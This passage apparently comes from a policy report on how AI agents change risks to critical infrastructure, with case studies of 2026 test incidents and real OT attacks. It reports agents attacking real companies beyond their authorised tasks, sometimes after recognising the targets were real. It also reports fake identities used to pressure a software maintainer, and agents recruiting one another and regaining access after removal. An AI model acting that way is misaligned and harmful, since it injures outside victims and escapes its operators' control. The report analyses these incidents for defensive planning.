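The independent account has limits. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and their agreement with the company excluded the events in training, the safeguards and the extent of the security damage. They used AI systems to read most of the transcripts, and wrote that these systems were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the account, although the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any important removals.

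### Similar incidents in other tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model broke into real systems belonging to one of three organisations. The earliest of these six dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but it and its testing partner had left the internet connected by mistake.

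| Model | Runs | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be real, then decided that it was a simulation |
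| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is rare, but developers run many tests, and a million runs at the same rate would produce about 43 intrusions. The newest model behaved best. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against concluding much from three incidents that were not a planned experiment.

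Britain's AISI had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

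AISI's test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear to the agent that it could not finish without going beyond the task. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to finish it properly, so the mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour.

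Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds (21 per cent), compared with one of the 35 Sol runs (3 per cent). These percentages are misleading if the runs are treated as independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

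In a test published in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Supply-chain attacks reach victims through software they trust. The test was entirely simulated, so it could not harm anyone.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's predecessor, Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Both results could be accurate, since the tests gave the models different tasks and different incentives to exceed their authorisation. A planner should therefore not use any single percentage as the probability that an agent will exceed its authorisation in ordinary use.

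None of the incidents described here was meant to disrupt an essential service. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But agents unintentionally caused one outage when they overloaded OpenAI's software server on 4 July. A utility's control network may be much less tolerant of unexpected traffic than a technology company's servers, so an agent that was only looking for information could still disrupt an essential service.

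### Test failures, or attacks without an attacker

One reading of these incidents is that companies ran dangerous tests carelessly and are answerable for the results. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers want). Its models had been told to attack something and had false information about what was real, much like a security tester who breaks into the wrong house because the client gave them the wrong address.

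OpenAI also had chances to prevent its incident. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym agents but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several such signs.

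The other reading is that these were attacks on real companies, and that no person wanted them. OpenAI wrote that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". A genie in a folk tale grants a wish as worded and ignores what the wisher meant. One of the METR report's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

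The defence that the agents were acting on false information is much weaker for OpenAI's agents than for Anthropic's. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company, probably without authorisation, and joined in anyway. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also continued after recognising that a system was real. A misconfigured test doesn't explain why these agents carried on, although it does explain how they reached their victims.

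Both readings can be right because they address different questions. Whether OpenAI was careless matters to a court deciding who should pay for the damage, but it doesn't help a company under attack work out what the intruder wants or how to make it stop. On the second reading, critical infrastructure faces an additional source of attacks that no hostile government or gang controls. On the first, developers can reduce those attacks by testing their models more safely.

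No one knows how often this will happen outside tests. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the incidents did not establish a pattern across the industry but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The models it used ran without the usual filters, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked what their agents did. Those assurances do not cover models anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

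### Deterrence, attribution, warning and negotiation

The usual tools of government work differently in each case:

| | Human attacker using an agent | Agent left alone with a target | Uncontrolled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Works about as well as before | Works on the person who launches it, but not once it is running | Works only on the developer or operator, by making carelessness expensive |
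| Attribution | Can identify the attacker and often the motive | Can identify who launched it, though the agent may have chosen the victim | Can identify the operator, who may not know what happened |
| Warning | Comes from the attacker's plans and preparations | Becomes harder after launch, with fewer messages to intercept | Comes from the developer's own records, as there is no hostile plan |
| Negotiation | Possible | Useful only if someone can still stop the agent | Nobody has demands, but the operator may be able to switch it off |

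The middle column describes an autonomous attack, and no criminal or state made one in any of the incidents above. Suppose, though, that a gang tells an agent to extort money from poorly protected organisations, and the agent picks the town's water utility. The police may trace the gang, but arresting its members would not restore the water supply. They never chose the utility and may have no way to call off the agent.

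The evidence on attributing attacks by uncontrolled agents is mixed. Attribution worked at Hugging Face, partly by luck. The company announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI reports that it did not find Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored until 20 July, after investigating an unrelated alarm. By then Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

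Anthropic's models attacked three organisations. Anthropic was able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed an intrusion, so neither had begun to work out who was responsible. They learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them. A less scrupulous developer, or one with worse records, might not have found the intrusions or reported them.

An intelligence agency watching hostile states in June 2026 could not have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, because no state was planning one. There were signs of it in OpenAI's monitoring systems for about six weeks. A utility that wanted warning of this kind of threat would have to get it from AI companies, either directly or through a government that required them to report.

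Negotiation was simpler than with a criminal gang because OpenAI had no reason to continue the attack and could stop the agents by ending the tests. This worked because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers.

Deterrence is the tool most likely to do harm. If an American company's stray agent entered a Chinese power company's network, investigators might correctly trace it to the United States and wrongly conclude that Washington had ordered it. American officials would call it an accident, but they might say the same of a deliberate attack. The Chinese government would have no reliable way to tell which it was when deciding whether to retaliate. It is therefore valuable for a developer to admit an incident quickly and show its records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

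### What an agent adds to a worm

Programs had escaped their makers' control before Stuxnet. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected and overloaded thousands of machines. In 2017 the NotPetya worm started with Ukrainian accounting software and spread well beyond its original target. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military.

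The Morris worm, released almost 40 years ago, is the closer precedent for an uncontrolled agent, because its author apparently did not mean to do any damage. The older tools also worked in that case, and a court convicted Morris in 1990. Several Western governments later publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya. In both cases, investigators could connect the damage to someone who had written an attack program and decided to release it. The Hugging Face case was different because nobody at OpenAI had written a program to break into the company.

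An agent can also respond when defenders close a route. A worm has a fixed list of ways to spread, and it stops once defenders have dealt with everything on the list. OpenAI dealt with the known routes on 5 and 6 July, and agents were using a different one by 8 July. If an attacker has the same chance of finding another route after every repair, the average number of repairs needed is:

Repairs needed = 1 ÷ (1 − chance of finding another route)

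| Chance of finding another route | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|
| 0% (a worm with one method) | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |

Each repair takes time, and the agent can keep working in the meantime. The formula does not account for the way some repairs close many routes at once. For example, taking a pump controller off the internet closes more routes than fixing one flaw in its software.

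Adaptation could make an agent less dangerous to bystanders. NotPetya damaged every vulnerable computer it reached. The OpenAI agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about their exercises, and they would have had little reason to enter a water utility. But an agent can choose a target for a trivial reason. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of the company's name, and an agent in a future test could attack a utility for an equally poor reason.

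### Whether agents can copy themselves

The incidents of 2026 are only weak evidence that agents will copy themselves and resist removal. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face because those that found a message board recruited others that were already running. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

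In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an agent would need to survive on its own, such as obtaining its model's weights and paying for computers. Models then could do many of the tasks, such as renting cloud computers, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. AISI did not think they posed a credible threat of replicating on their own. Today's models are far more capable, so the result is now a better guide to which steps are hard than to whether current models can do them.

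One of Anthropic's incidents offers more recent evidence about whether agents can get money. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its malicious package, and it needed a phone number to open one. It tried several ways to get money for a number, all of which failed, and then found a free email provider that didn't require one. An agent that can't pay for a phone number is unlikely to be able to rent a rack of specialised processors, but Mythos 5 was able to get the email account without money. One run is also too little evidence to show what the same model could do if someone told it to earn money.

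The agents' work outlasted the individual agents. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the software server and used them to regain administrator access. AISI's agents similarly reused accounts that an earlier agent had set up. Such information is much smaller than a model's weights and can stay on an ordinary server for months. Anyone clearing up after an agent has to find its notes and passwords as well as stop the program.

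OpenAI took a long time to clean up, even though it owned the model and the machines. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they believed they had shut down every model in the family responsible, but on 29 July they found another version in use. An agent that copied itself onto strangers' computers would presumably be harder to remove. On the public evidence, no incident described here involved such copying, but it remains a reasonable fear about future models.

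### Whether events have overtaken the 2025 forecast

In May 2025 the NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. The Hugging Face intrusion meets most of that description. Without a person directing them, agents got out of a restricted network, chose a victim, discovered unknown flaws in its systems, moved through those systems and copied private data. OpenAI says organisations should no longer assume sophisticated operations need continuous human direction.

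The Hugging Face intrusion also partly addresses the objection that AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders. Hugging Face has staff who protect its systems, and they discovered the intrusion and announced it within days, but the agents had already taken data. A single success doesn't show how often agents would get past such a team.

A sceptic could still say that the forecast was about attackers, and that no attacker has yet shown this ability. OpenAI supplied an unreleased model, removed its safeguards, launched it on an enormous scale and let some agents use what it called an "incredibly large amount" of reasoning. Few gangs could do the same. The agents also had several days and no particular need to stay hidden, and they failed to improve their scores, which was their only aim.

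The forecast is out of date about what AI can do, but it may still be right about what hostile states and criminals have. The analysts' probability was not necessarily a mistake, since an event with a 25 to 35 per cent chance should happen about three times in ten. Their statement that skilled attackers would have to stay in the loop has held up worse, because they gave it no probability and no human attacker was in the loop at Hugging Face.

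How long the rest of the forecast holds depends on who can get a capable model. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, which according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI strengthened its misuse protections at the same time, and it can cut off users it catches, which the developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 cannot do. AISI found that two other recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

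If the same delay applied to the model behind the July intrusion, people could download something comparable between November 2026 and February 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI measured the delay from public releases, and OpenAI never released this model. Running hundreds of agents for days would also take computing power that a state could afford more easily than a gang. Even so, an operator reviewing its plans at the end of 2026 should assume that a well-funded attacker may already be able to attempt a fully automated intrusion into its office network.

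## What it takes to cause physical disruption

The strongest infrastructure-specific argument for the incremental framing is that breaking into a utility's network does not by itself stop the utility's service. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no knowledge of physical equipment such as turbines. If stopping a turbine takes knowledge, access and equipment that AI can't supply, better hacking agents will cause many more intrusions into office networks but few additional outages.

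### Barriers inside a well-run plant

A well-run utility puts a firewall between its office and OT networks and lets only a few connections through. An AI agent can search for a forgotten connection for longer than a person can, but this only helps if one exists.

An intruder who reaches a plant's control network still faces a system that is set up differently from any other plant's. The number 40 in a controller's memory might be a pump's speed at one plant and a valve's position at another. Closing the wrong valve might only send the water down a different pipe.

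Safety systems limit the damage from an attacker's lucky guess. A relay can disconnect a motor that draws too much current, and a spring-loaded valve, which has no computer to hack, can release excess pressure.

Staff can also take over by hand, and a stored reserve gives them time to do it:

Hours without service = hours to restore supply − hours of reserve

If the invented town's tanks hold 18 hours of water and the staff restart the pumps in 3 hours, nobody loses water. If the attackers ruin the controllers and replacing them takes 30 hours, the town has no water for 12 hours. An attacker who wants a long outage therefore has to slow down the repair as well as stop the pumps.

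Attackers also find it hard to test a plan before using it. An intruder who gets a command wrong on an office computer can usually try again, but a mistake in a plant may set off an alarm and bring an engineer to the site. Attackers can practise on equipment they buy, though few could buy a whole treatment works. They could build a simulation instead, and AI would probably make that quicker. But a simulation based on stolen drawings would repeat any errors in them, and the drawings of an old plant may be out of date.

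### The Polish energy attacks of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, one of the country's three national incident response teams, investigated the attacks. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* likens them to arson because the attackers wanted only to destroy.

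At the farms, the attackers came in through firewalls that accepted remote logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication. Many of the devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto controllers, which restarted endlessly. Grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid.

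In two cases, the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. They did this by deleting files through an account with a default password. Following the manufacturer's installation instructions would have closed that account. A networked safety device can therefore be as exposed as the equipment it protects.

The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network on and off since March, stealing passwords and looking for industrial control systems. On the day of the attack, they launched a program to destroy data. Security software stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines, and a modified version failed the same afternoon.

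The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, came closest to causing an outage. Investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct it. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the intruders first took over a mobile router at a wind farm. The router gave them access to a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. There they found a controller at the heat plant, again with a default password, and used it to enter the plant's OT.

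The plant's separation failed because the private network let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found that this arrangement is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. As far as the team knows, nobody had previously used such a network to reach OT in a real attack.

The intruders explored the plant for a week and made mistakes. They failed to log in to its firewall, and they later tried to reach some motor drives through the wrong port. On the morning of the attack they switched several controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The attackers also reset ten network devices and gave them unreachable addresses to delay the repair. At about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network, staff began to recover by wiping the controllers and reloading backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

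Patient attackers with a few default passwords can already stop a turbine, but in this case they could not keep it stopped because the plant's staff had working backups and acted quickly.

The plant's managers first blamed the stoppage on maintenance contractors. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks that day. Other small stoppages may have been recorded as faults, so the public record of attacks on OT is probably incomplete.

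CERT Polska found one probable use of AI in the campaign. The program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, so a language model had likely written part of it. The code was apparently meant to be faster than overwriting whole files, but it was much slower. Investigators did not report any AI use in the attacks on the farms or the heat plants. They found signs of automation there, such as commands sent in quick succession, but an ordinary script can do that. The route through the mobile network was new, but that is not in itself evidence of AI, and no one has shown that AI helped the attackers find it.

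### The French refrigeration attacks of October 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French food businesses, mostly supermarkets. Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados* reports that they got in through control pages open to the internet, then started defrosting cycles with no time limit, raised the defrosting temperature and switched off the temperature alarms.

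A cyberattack on French supermarkets' refrigeration systems caused food losses of several tens of millions of euros and started at least 15 fires, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques*. Two shops in Alsace lost €270,000 of stock between them, Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* reports. A manager in Normandy arrived to find his freezers heating at 40°C and had to throw away €3,000 of food, though the freezers were working again later that day, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*.

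Most of the barriers that protect a large plant were missing. Defrosting is a normal function of a freezer, so the attackers didn't have to learn how each shop worked. They could practise on a controller they had bought. The fires show that changing ordinary settings on even simple equipment can cause physical damage.

Weaknesses in Danfoss equipment were also publicly known. The manufacturer told AFP that most of its affected products were old ones that "no longer receive software or security updates", as Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports. In August, researchers from the security company Claroty had shown at a conference how to disable cooling through one Danfoss controller while it displayed false temperatures. A scan on 19 August found 3,726 controllers of that model reachable from the internet.

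On 9 November France blamed the sabotage of refrigerators in 700 supermarkets on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards also known as CyberAv3ngers. Iran rejected the accusation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) reports, citing the official French analysis, that the unit has had scripts for controlling Siemens and Rockwell industrial equipment since June 2024. If so, it had some ability to attack such equipment more than two years before it struck France, and its choices probably limited it as much as its skills did.

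Nobody had found evidence of AI use by 19 October, according to Arab48's *التحقيقات تكشف تفاصيل حادثة اختراق 700 متجر في فرنسا* (2026). The clues France described in November included traces of Farsi and the use of FOFA, a tool for finding exposed systems. These clues help identify the attackers but do not show that AI was involved. Nor did the attack need AI, since Ken Munro, a partner at the British security company Pen Test Partners, called it relatively simple and thought skilled teenagers could have carried it out.

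A second wave of attacks hit refrigeration in at least 11 European countries in early November, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). The French analysis did not attribute this wave to anyone. One target was a company that supplies cold storage to the French blood service. TechRadar's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir piraté les congélateurs de 700 supermarchés* reports that staff quickly noticed the rising temperatures and corrected them, so the attack had no serious effect. The attackers who hit the supermarkets had struck overnight, when shops had few or no staff to notice.

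TechRadar also lists two attacks from August 2026 in which Iran-linked groups are suspects. One shut down a British power station for several days, and the other targeted more than 30 water services in Minnesota. If the account of the power station is right, such groups can already cause longer stoppages than the one in Poland.

### How attackers avoid the barriers

The French attack illustrates the best reply to the incremental argument. Many operators do not run the kind of plant that the argument describes. They run a few standard devices, often connected to the internet so that a contractor can check them remotely. An attacker who learns to misuse one such device can use the same method everywhere it is installed:

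Cost per site = (cost of developing the method ÷ number of similar sites) + cost of attacking each site

Suppose a method costs £50,000 to develop and £100 to use at each site:

| | One unique plant | 700 similar sites, cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | £50,100 | £171 |
| AI halves the development cost | £25,100 | £136 |
| AI halves the cost of attacking each site | £50,050 | £121 |

An AI system that did half the engineering would nearly halve the cost of attacking a unique plant, but would cut the cost of a mass attack by only about a fifth. Attackers targeting 700 sites gain more from help with routine work, such as finding exposed devices and logging in to them. AI that is good at hacking office systems but poor at engineering could therefore still make attacks like the French one more common.

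Default passwords are not confined to one country or brand. After the attacks in Poland, the American cyber security agency CISA warned in *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* that the problem was "not limited to specific vendors". CISA told operators to require the firms that install their equipment to change the passwords.

Attackers can also disrupt a service without touching its OT, for example by attacking a supermarket's ordering system instead of its freezers. In 2025, hackers attacked the British supermarket chain Co-op, apparently to extort money. The Business Times reports that the attack disrupted deliveries, left some shops short of fresh food and cost the chain more than £200 million in sales. The Co-op's loss was probably larger than that of all 700 French sites together, although the Co-op figure measures lost sales and the French one measures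 spoiled food.

An attack on office computers disrupts a physical service only where the service depends on those computers from hour to hour. A supermarket that can't place orders runs short of food within days, but a water utility can still supply water when it can't send bills, unless managers shut down the plant as a precaution.

AI could supply process knowledge, an understanding of how the machinery and its controls work together. Much of this knowledge is in manufacturers' published manuals. More is in the operator's own files, which is probably why the intruders in Poland searched stolen emails for documents about control systems and OT network upgrades. A language model can read all of this far faster than a person can, but it would miss what nobody wrote down, such as the fact that a gauge sticks or that the night shift always leaves one pump in manual mode.

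### An AI-assisted attempt on a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, an American industrial security company, to examine the utility intrusion. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and described their contents in *AI in the Breach*.

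The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that connected the office to industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no interest in OT and little knowledge of it, but Claude identified the server as an important target without being told what it was. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, listed default passwords and others the utility might have chosen, and tried them automatically on the server's login page. None worked. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had got into the OT.

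Claude also wrote the intrusion's main program, which had 17,000 lines and used publicly known techniques. Another program went from basic to professional in two days. Dragos concluded that AI had cut toolmaking from days or weeks to hours, but had not given the attacker any new ability to manipulate industrial equipment.

The case is good evidence that AI can help an attacker find OT, and it suggests a change in who might attack it. An intruder who came for personal data may never notice a server that leads to the pumps. If an AI system identifies the server, the intruder can consider attacking the pumps, an option that used to require an interest in engineering. Most data thieves would presumably ignore it, but some might see a chance to demand a larger ransom.

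The failed login is weaker evidence that the barrier between office and OT networks will hold, because Claude was trying default passwords, which worked on many devices in Poland. The same attempt might have succeeded at a less careful utility, though the attacker would still have had to work out what to do with the controls.

Because an attacker has to get past several barriers in turn, lowering even one of them can matter a great deal. These invented figures show the effect for every 100 intrusions into utilities' offices:

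| | Find a route to the OT | Get across | Cause an outage once inside | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| AI helps find the route | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.8 |
| AI also supplies process knowledge | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4 |

In the second row, AI helps only with finding the route, which is the help Dragos observed, and outages are eight times as common. To cancel this out, utilities would have to cut an attacker's chance of getting across from 10 per cent to 1.25 per cent, or to 0.25 per cent if AI also supplied process knowledge.

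Dragos says its investigations have not found attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and it criticises public discussion for exaggerating the danger. It also expects attackers to need less knowledge of OT as models get better at interpreting industrial software. Dragos sells the kind of network monitoring it recommends, so it has an interest in persuading operators that firewalls and passwords are not enough. It has less to gain from playing down autonomous attacks, which makes its scepticism about them more credible. But the Mexican campaign ended in February 2026, before the release of the models that did best in official tests.

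### AISI's industrial control range

AISI has a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, alongside the corporate range on which models began completing whole attacks in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model starts with access to the network and has to get through ordinary IT before it reaches the controls. There are no human defenders. The results up to May 2026 were:

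| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Did not finish |
| GPT-5.5 | Did not finish |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that no model had finished the range when GPT-5.5 was tested. The failures are weak evidence about the models' industrial skill. AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of the range, so the test did not show whether it could have handled the controls.

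The later version's success is more informative, because it must have completed the industrial steps as well. If Cooling Tower's seven steps were independent and equally hard, the model would have to succeed at each one about 84 per cent of the time to finish three times in ten. The same version finished the 32-step corporate range six times in ten, which on the same assumptions would require about 98 per cent success at each step. On this rough calculation, the average step in Cooling Tower was much harder for the model. The size of the difference is uncertain, because there were only ten attempts on each range, and a step on one range may involve far more work than a step on the other.

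The result challenges the view that AI can replace the hacker but never the engineer, though it does not show that a model could stop a real plant. AISI's staff built the range so that an attack was possible, whereas a real utility may have no open route to its controls. Failed attempts also had no consequences, as on the corporate range, but seven of them in a real plant would probably have led the operator to disconnect the network.

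### Which barriers AI lowers

No one has established that AI helped with the attacks that did the most physical damage, and AI has reached industrial controls only in a simulation.

| Barrier | Effect of AI so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a route to the OT | Lowered | Claude picked out the industrial server in Mexico |
| Separated networks | Lowered where passwords or software are weak, but a missing connection still stops an agent | The login attempts in Mexico failed |
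| Site-specific engineering | Partly lowered in simulation, untested at a real plant | Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower |
| Safety systems | Untested for those that run on computers, standing for purely mechanical ones | People disabled relays in Poland without any established use of AI |
| Manual control and repair | Standing | Staff in Poland restored the plant during the attack |
| Testing a plan in advance | Untested | No public case of AI rehearsing an attack on a plant |

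Manual control remains a safeguard in that AI has not changed what staff can do on site. Attackers could still overload it by striking many places at once, since an engineer can restart only one pumping station at a time. If a utility has four engineers who each need three hours per site, they can restore 12 sites in nine hours, but 60 sites would take 45 hours. If each town's tanks held 18 hours of water, the first towns in the queue would notice nothing, but the last would be without water for more than a day.

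The barriers that still hold or remain untested mostly protect large plants with separate networks, trained staff and their own engineering. For these operators, the incremental framing still better describes how AI has changed the risk of physical disruption so far. The French supermarkets had few of these barriers, and the same is true of a small water company whose pump controller is on the internet with its default password. Attackers could disrupt such services before AI agents existed, so AI mainly affects how many attackers try and how many places they can reach.

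## What each framing implies for preparedness

An operator that accepts the incremental framing will spend mainly on keeping intruders out, since it expects more intrusion attempts of the kinds that defenders already know how to stop. An operator that accepts the discontinuous framing assumes that some intruders will get in anyway, perhaps at hundreds of organisations in the same week, so it will also spend on preparing to run its service without computers. Governments face a similar choice between helping operators fix known weaknesses faster and preparing for attacks that no operator could handle alone.

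| | Incremental framing | Discontinuous framing |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Each organisation's computers and networks | The service itself, and other services that depend on it |
| Time available to respond | Hours or days to install a fix or remove an intruder | Minutes before damage starts, then perhaps weeks without outside help |
| Who acts | The operator's security staff, its suppliers and its regulator | Plant staff, neighbouring operators, national government, AI developers and cloud companies |
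| Main measures | Patching, access control, network separation, monitoring, replacing old systems | Fallback operation, plans for many failures at once, shutting down uncontrolled agents, reporting by developers, automated defence, limits on offensive systems |
| What an exercise should rehearse | One break-in at the operator's own offices, from the first alert to restoring the backups | Several days of running by hand while the neighbours are also down and nobody knows who the attacker is |

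The response times are approximate. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours. The estimate of minutes comes from experiments in which AI broke into small networks in 12 to 70 minutes.

### Measures that follow from the incremental framing

An operator has little control over how many people try to attack it, so most incremental measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Patching removes known flaws. Access control, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login, makes a stolen password less useful. Network separation keeps an intruder in the office network from reaching the pump controls. Monitoring gives staff a chance to remove an intruder who is still exploring the network, and replacing old systems removes equipment that nobody can patch any more.

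Cheap and persistent attackers change which of these measures is worth most. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

Chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

| Chance per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0% (route removed) | 0% | 0% |

Halving the attacker's chance of success on each attempt helps a good deal against someone who tries 100 times, but hardly at all against an agent that tries 1,000 times. Training staff to recognise phishing is this type of measure, whereas taking a login page off the internet works equally well however many times the attacker tries. This calculation overstates the risk where monitoring is good, because staff may notice the first 20 attempts and block the rest.

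Attacks in the autumn of 2026 gave this approach some support. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks since September using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run ordinary hacking tools, read the results and adapt its next attempt. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they gave attackers no new abilities and exploited no new weaknesses. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims starting to look for signs of AI, but it is an early indication of the surge that the caseload to August did not show. An operator that had already fixed its internet-facing systems would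 have been a poor target for attacks like these.

Each measure has limits. Defenders cannot patch a flaw they have not found. Access control does little against an attacker who misdirects an AI agent already allowed on the network, which Csernatoni and Pawlak consider the distinctive danger of such agents. Separation works only if the operator knows about every connection, and the operator of the Polish heat plant did not. Replacing a plant's controllers can take years. None of these measures helps staff supply water once the controllers have stopped.

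### Measures that follow from the discontinuous framing

Dubber and Lazar ask states to keep military cyber agents away from rogue actors, research ways to weaken any that escape, and invest in infrastructure that can cope with the damage. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for Carnegie Europe, want the European Union to supervise agents while they are running as well as before their release. Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, summarise the IAPS position as three questions for policymakers: how to assess an emerging capability, how to defend against it, and how to avoid creating new risks by using it themselves.

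#### Running without computers

Dubber and Lazar call fallback equipment "analogue redundancy". At a waterworks it could mean valves with handwheels, gauges with needles, and staff who have practised using them. An agent cannot turn a handwheel over a network. The measure follows from the premise that agents resist removal. If defenders can't be sure an agent has gone, they can't safely reconnect the controllers, and staff have to work without the controllers until the search is over.

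Most operators could not run everything by hand, so they need to decide in advance what to keep running. On 1 October 2026 the NCSC published guidance on highly disruptive attacks. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) explains that the guidance covers the immediate response, a return to "minimum viable operations", and the longer rebuilding. For the invented town, the minimum might be a supply to the hospital and half the usual flow to homes. Tanks that hold 18 hours of water at normal demand would last about 36 hours at half. If the attackers had ruined the controllers and replacing them took 30 hours, the town would have water at reduced pressure throughout, instead of none for the last 12 hours.

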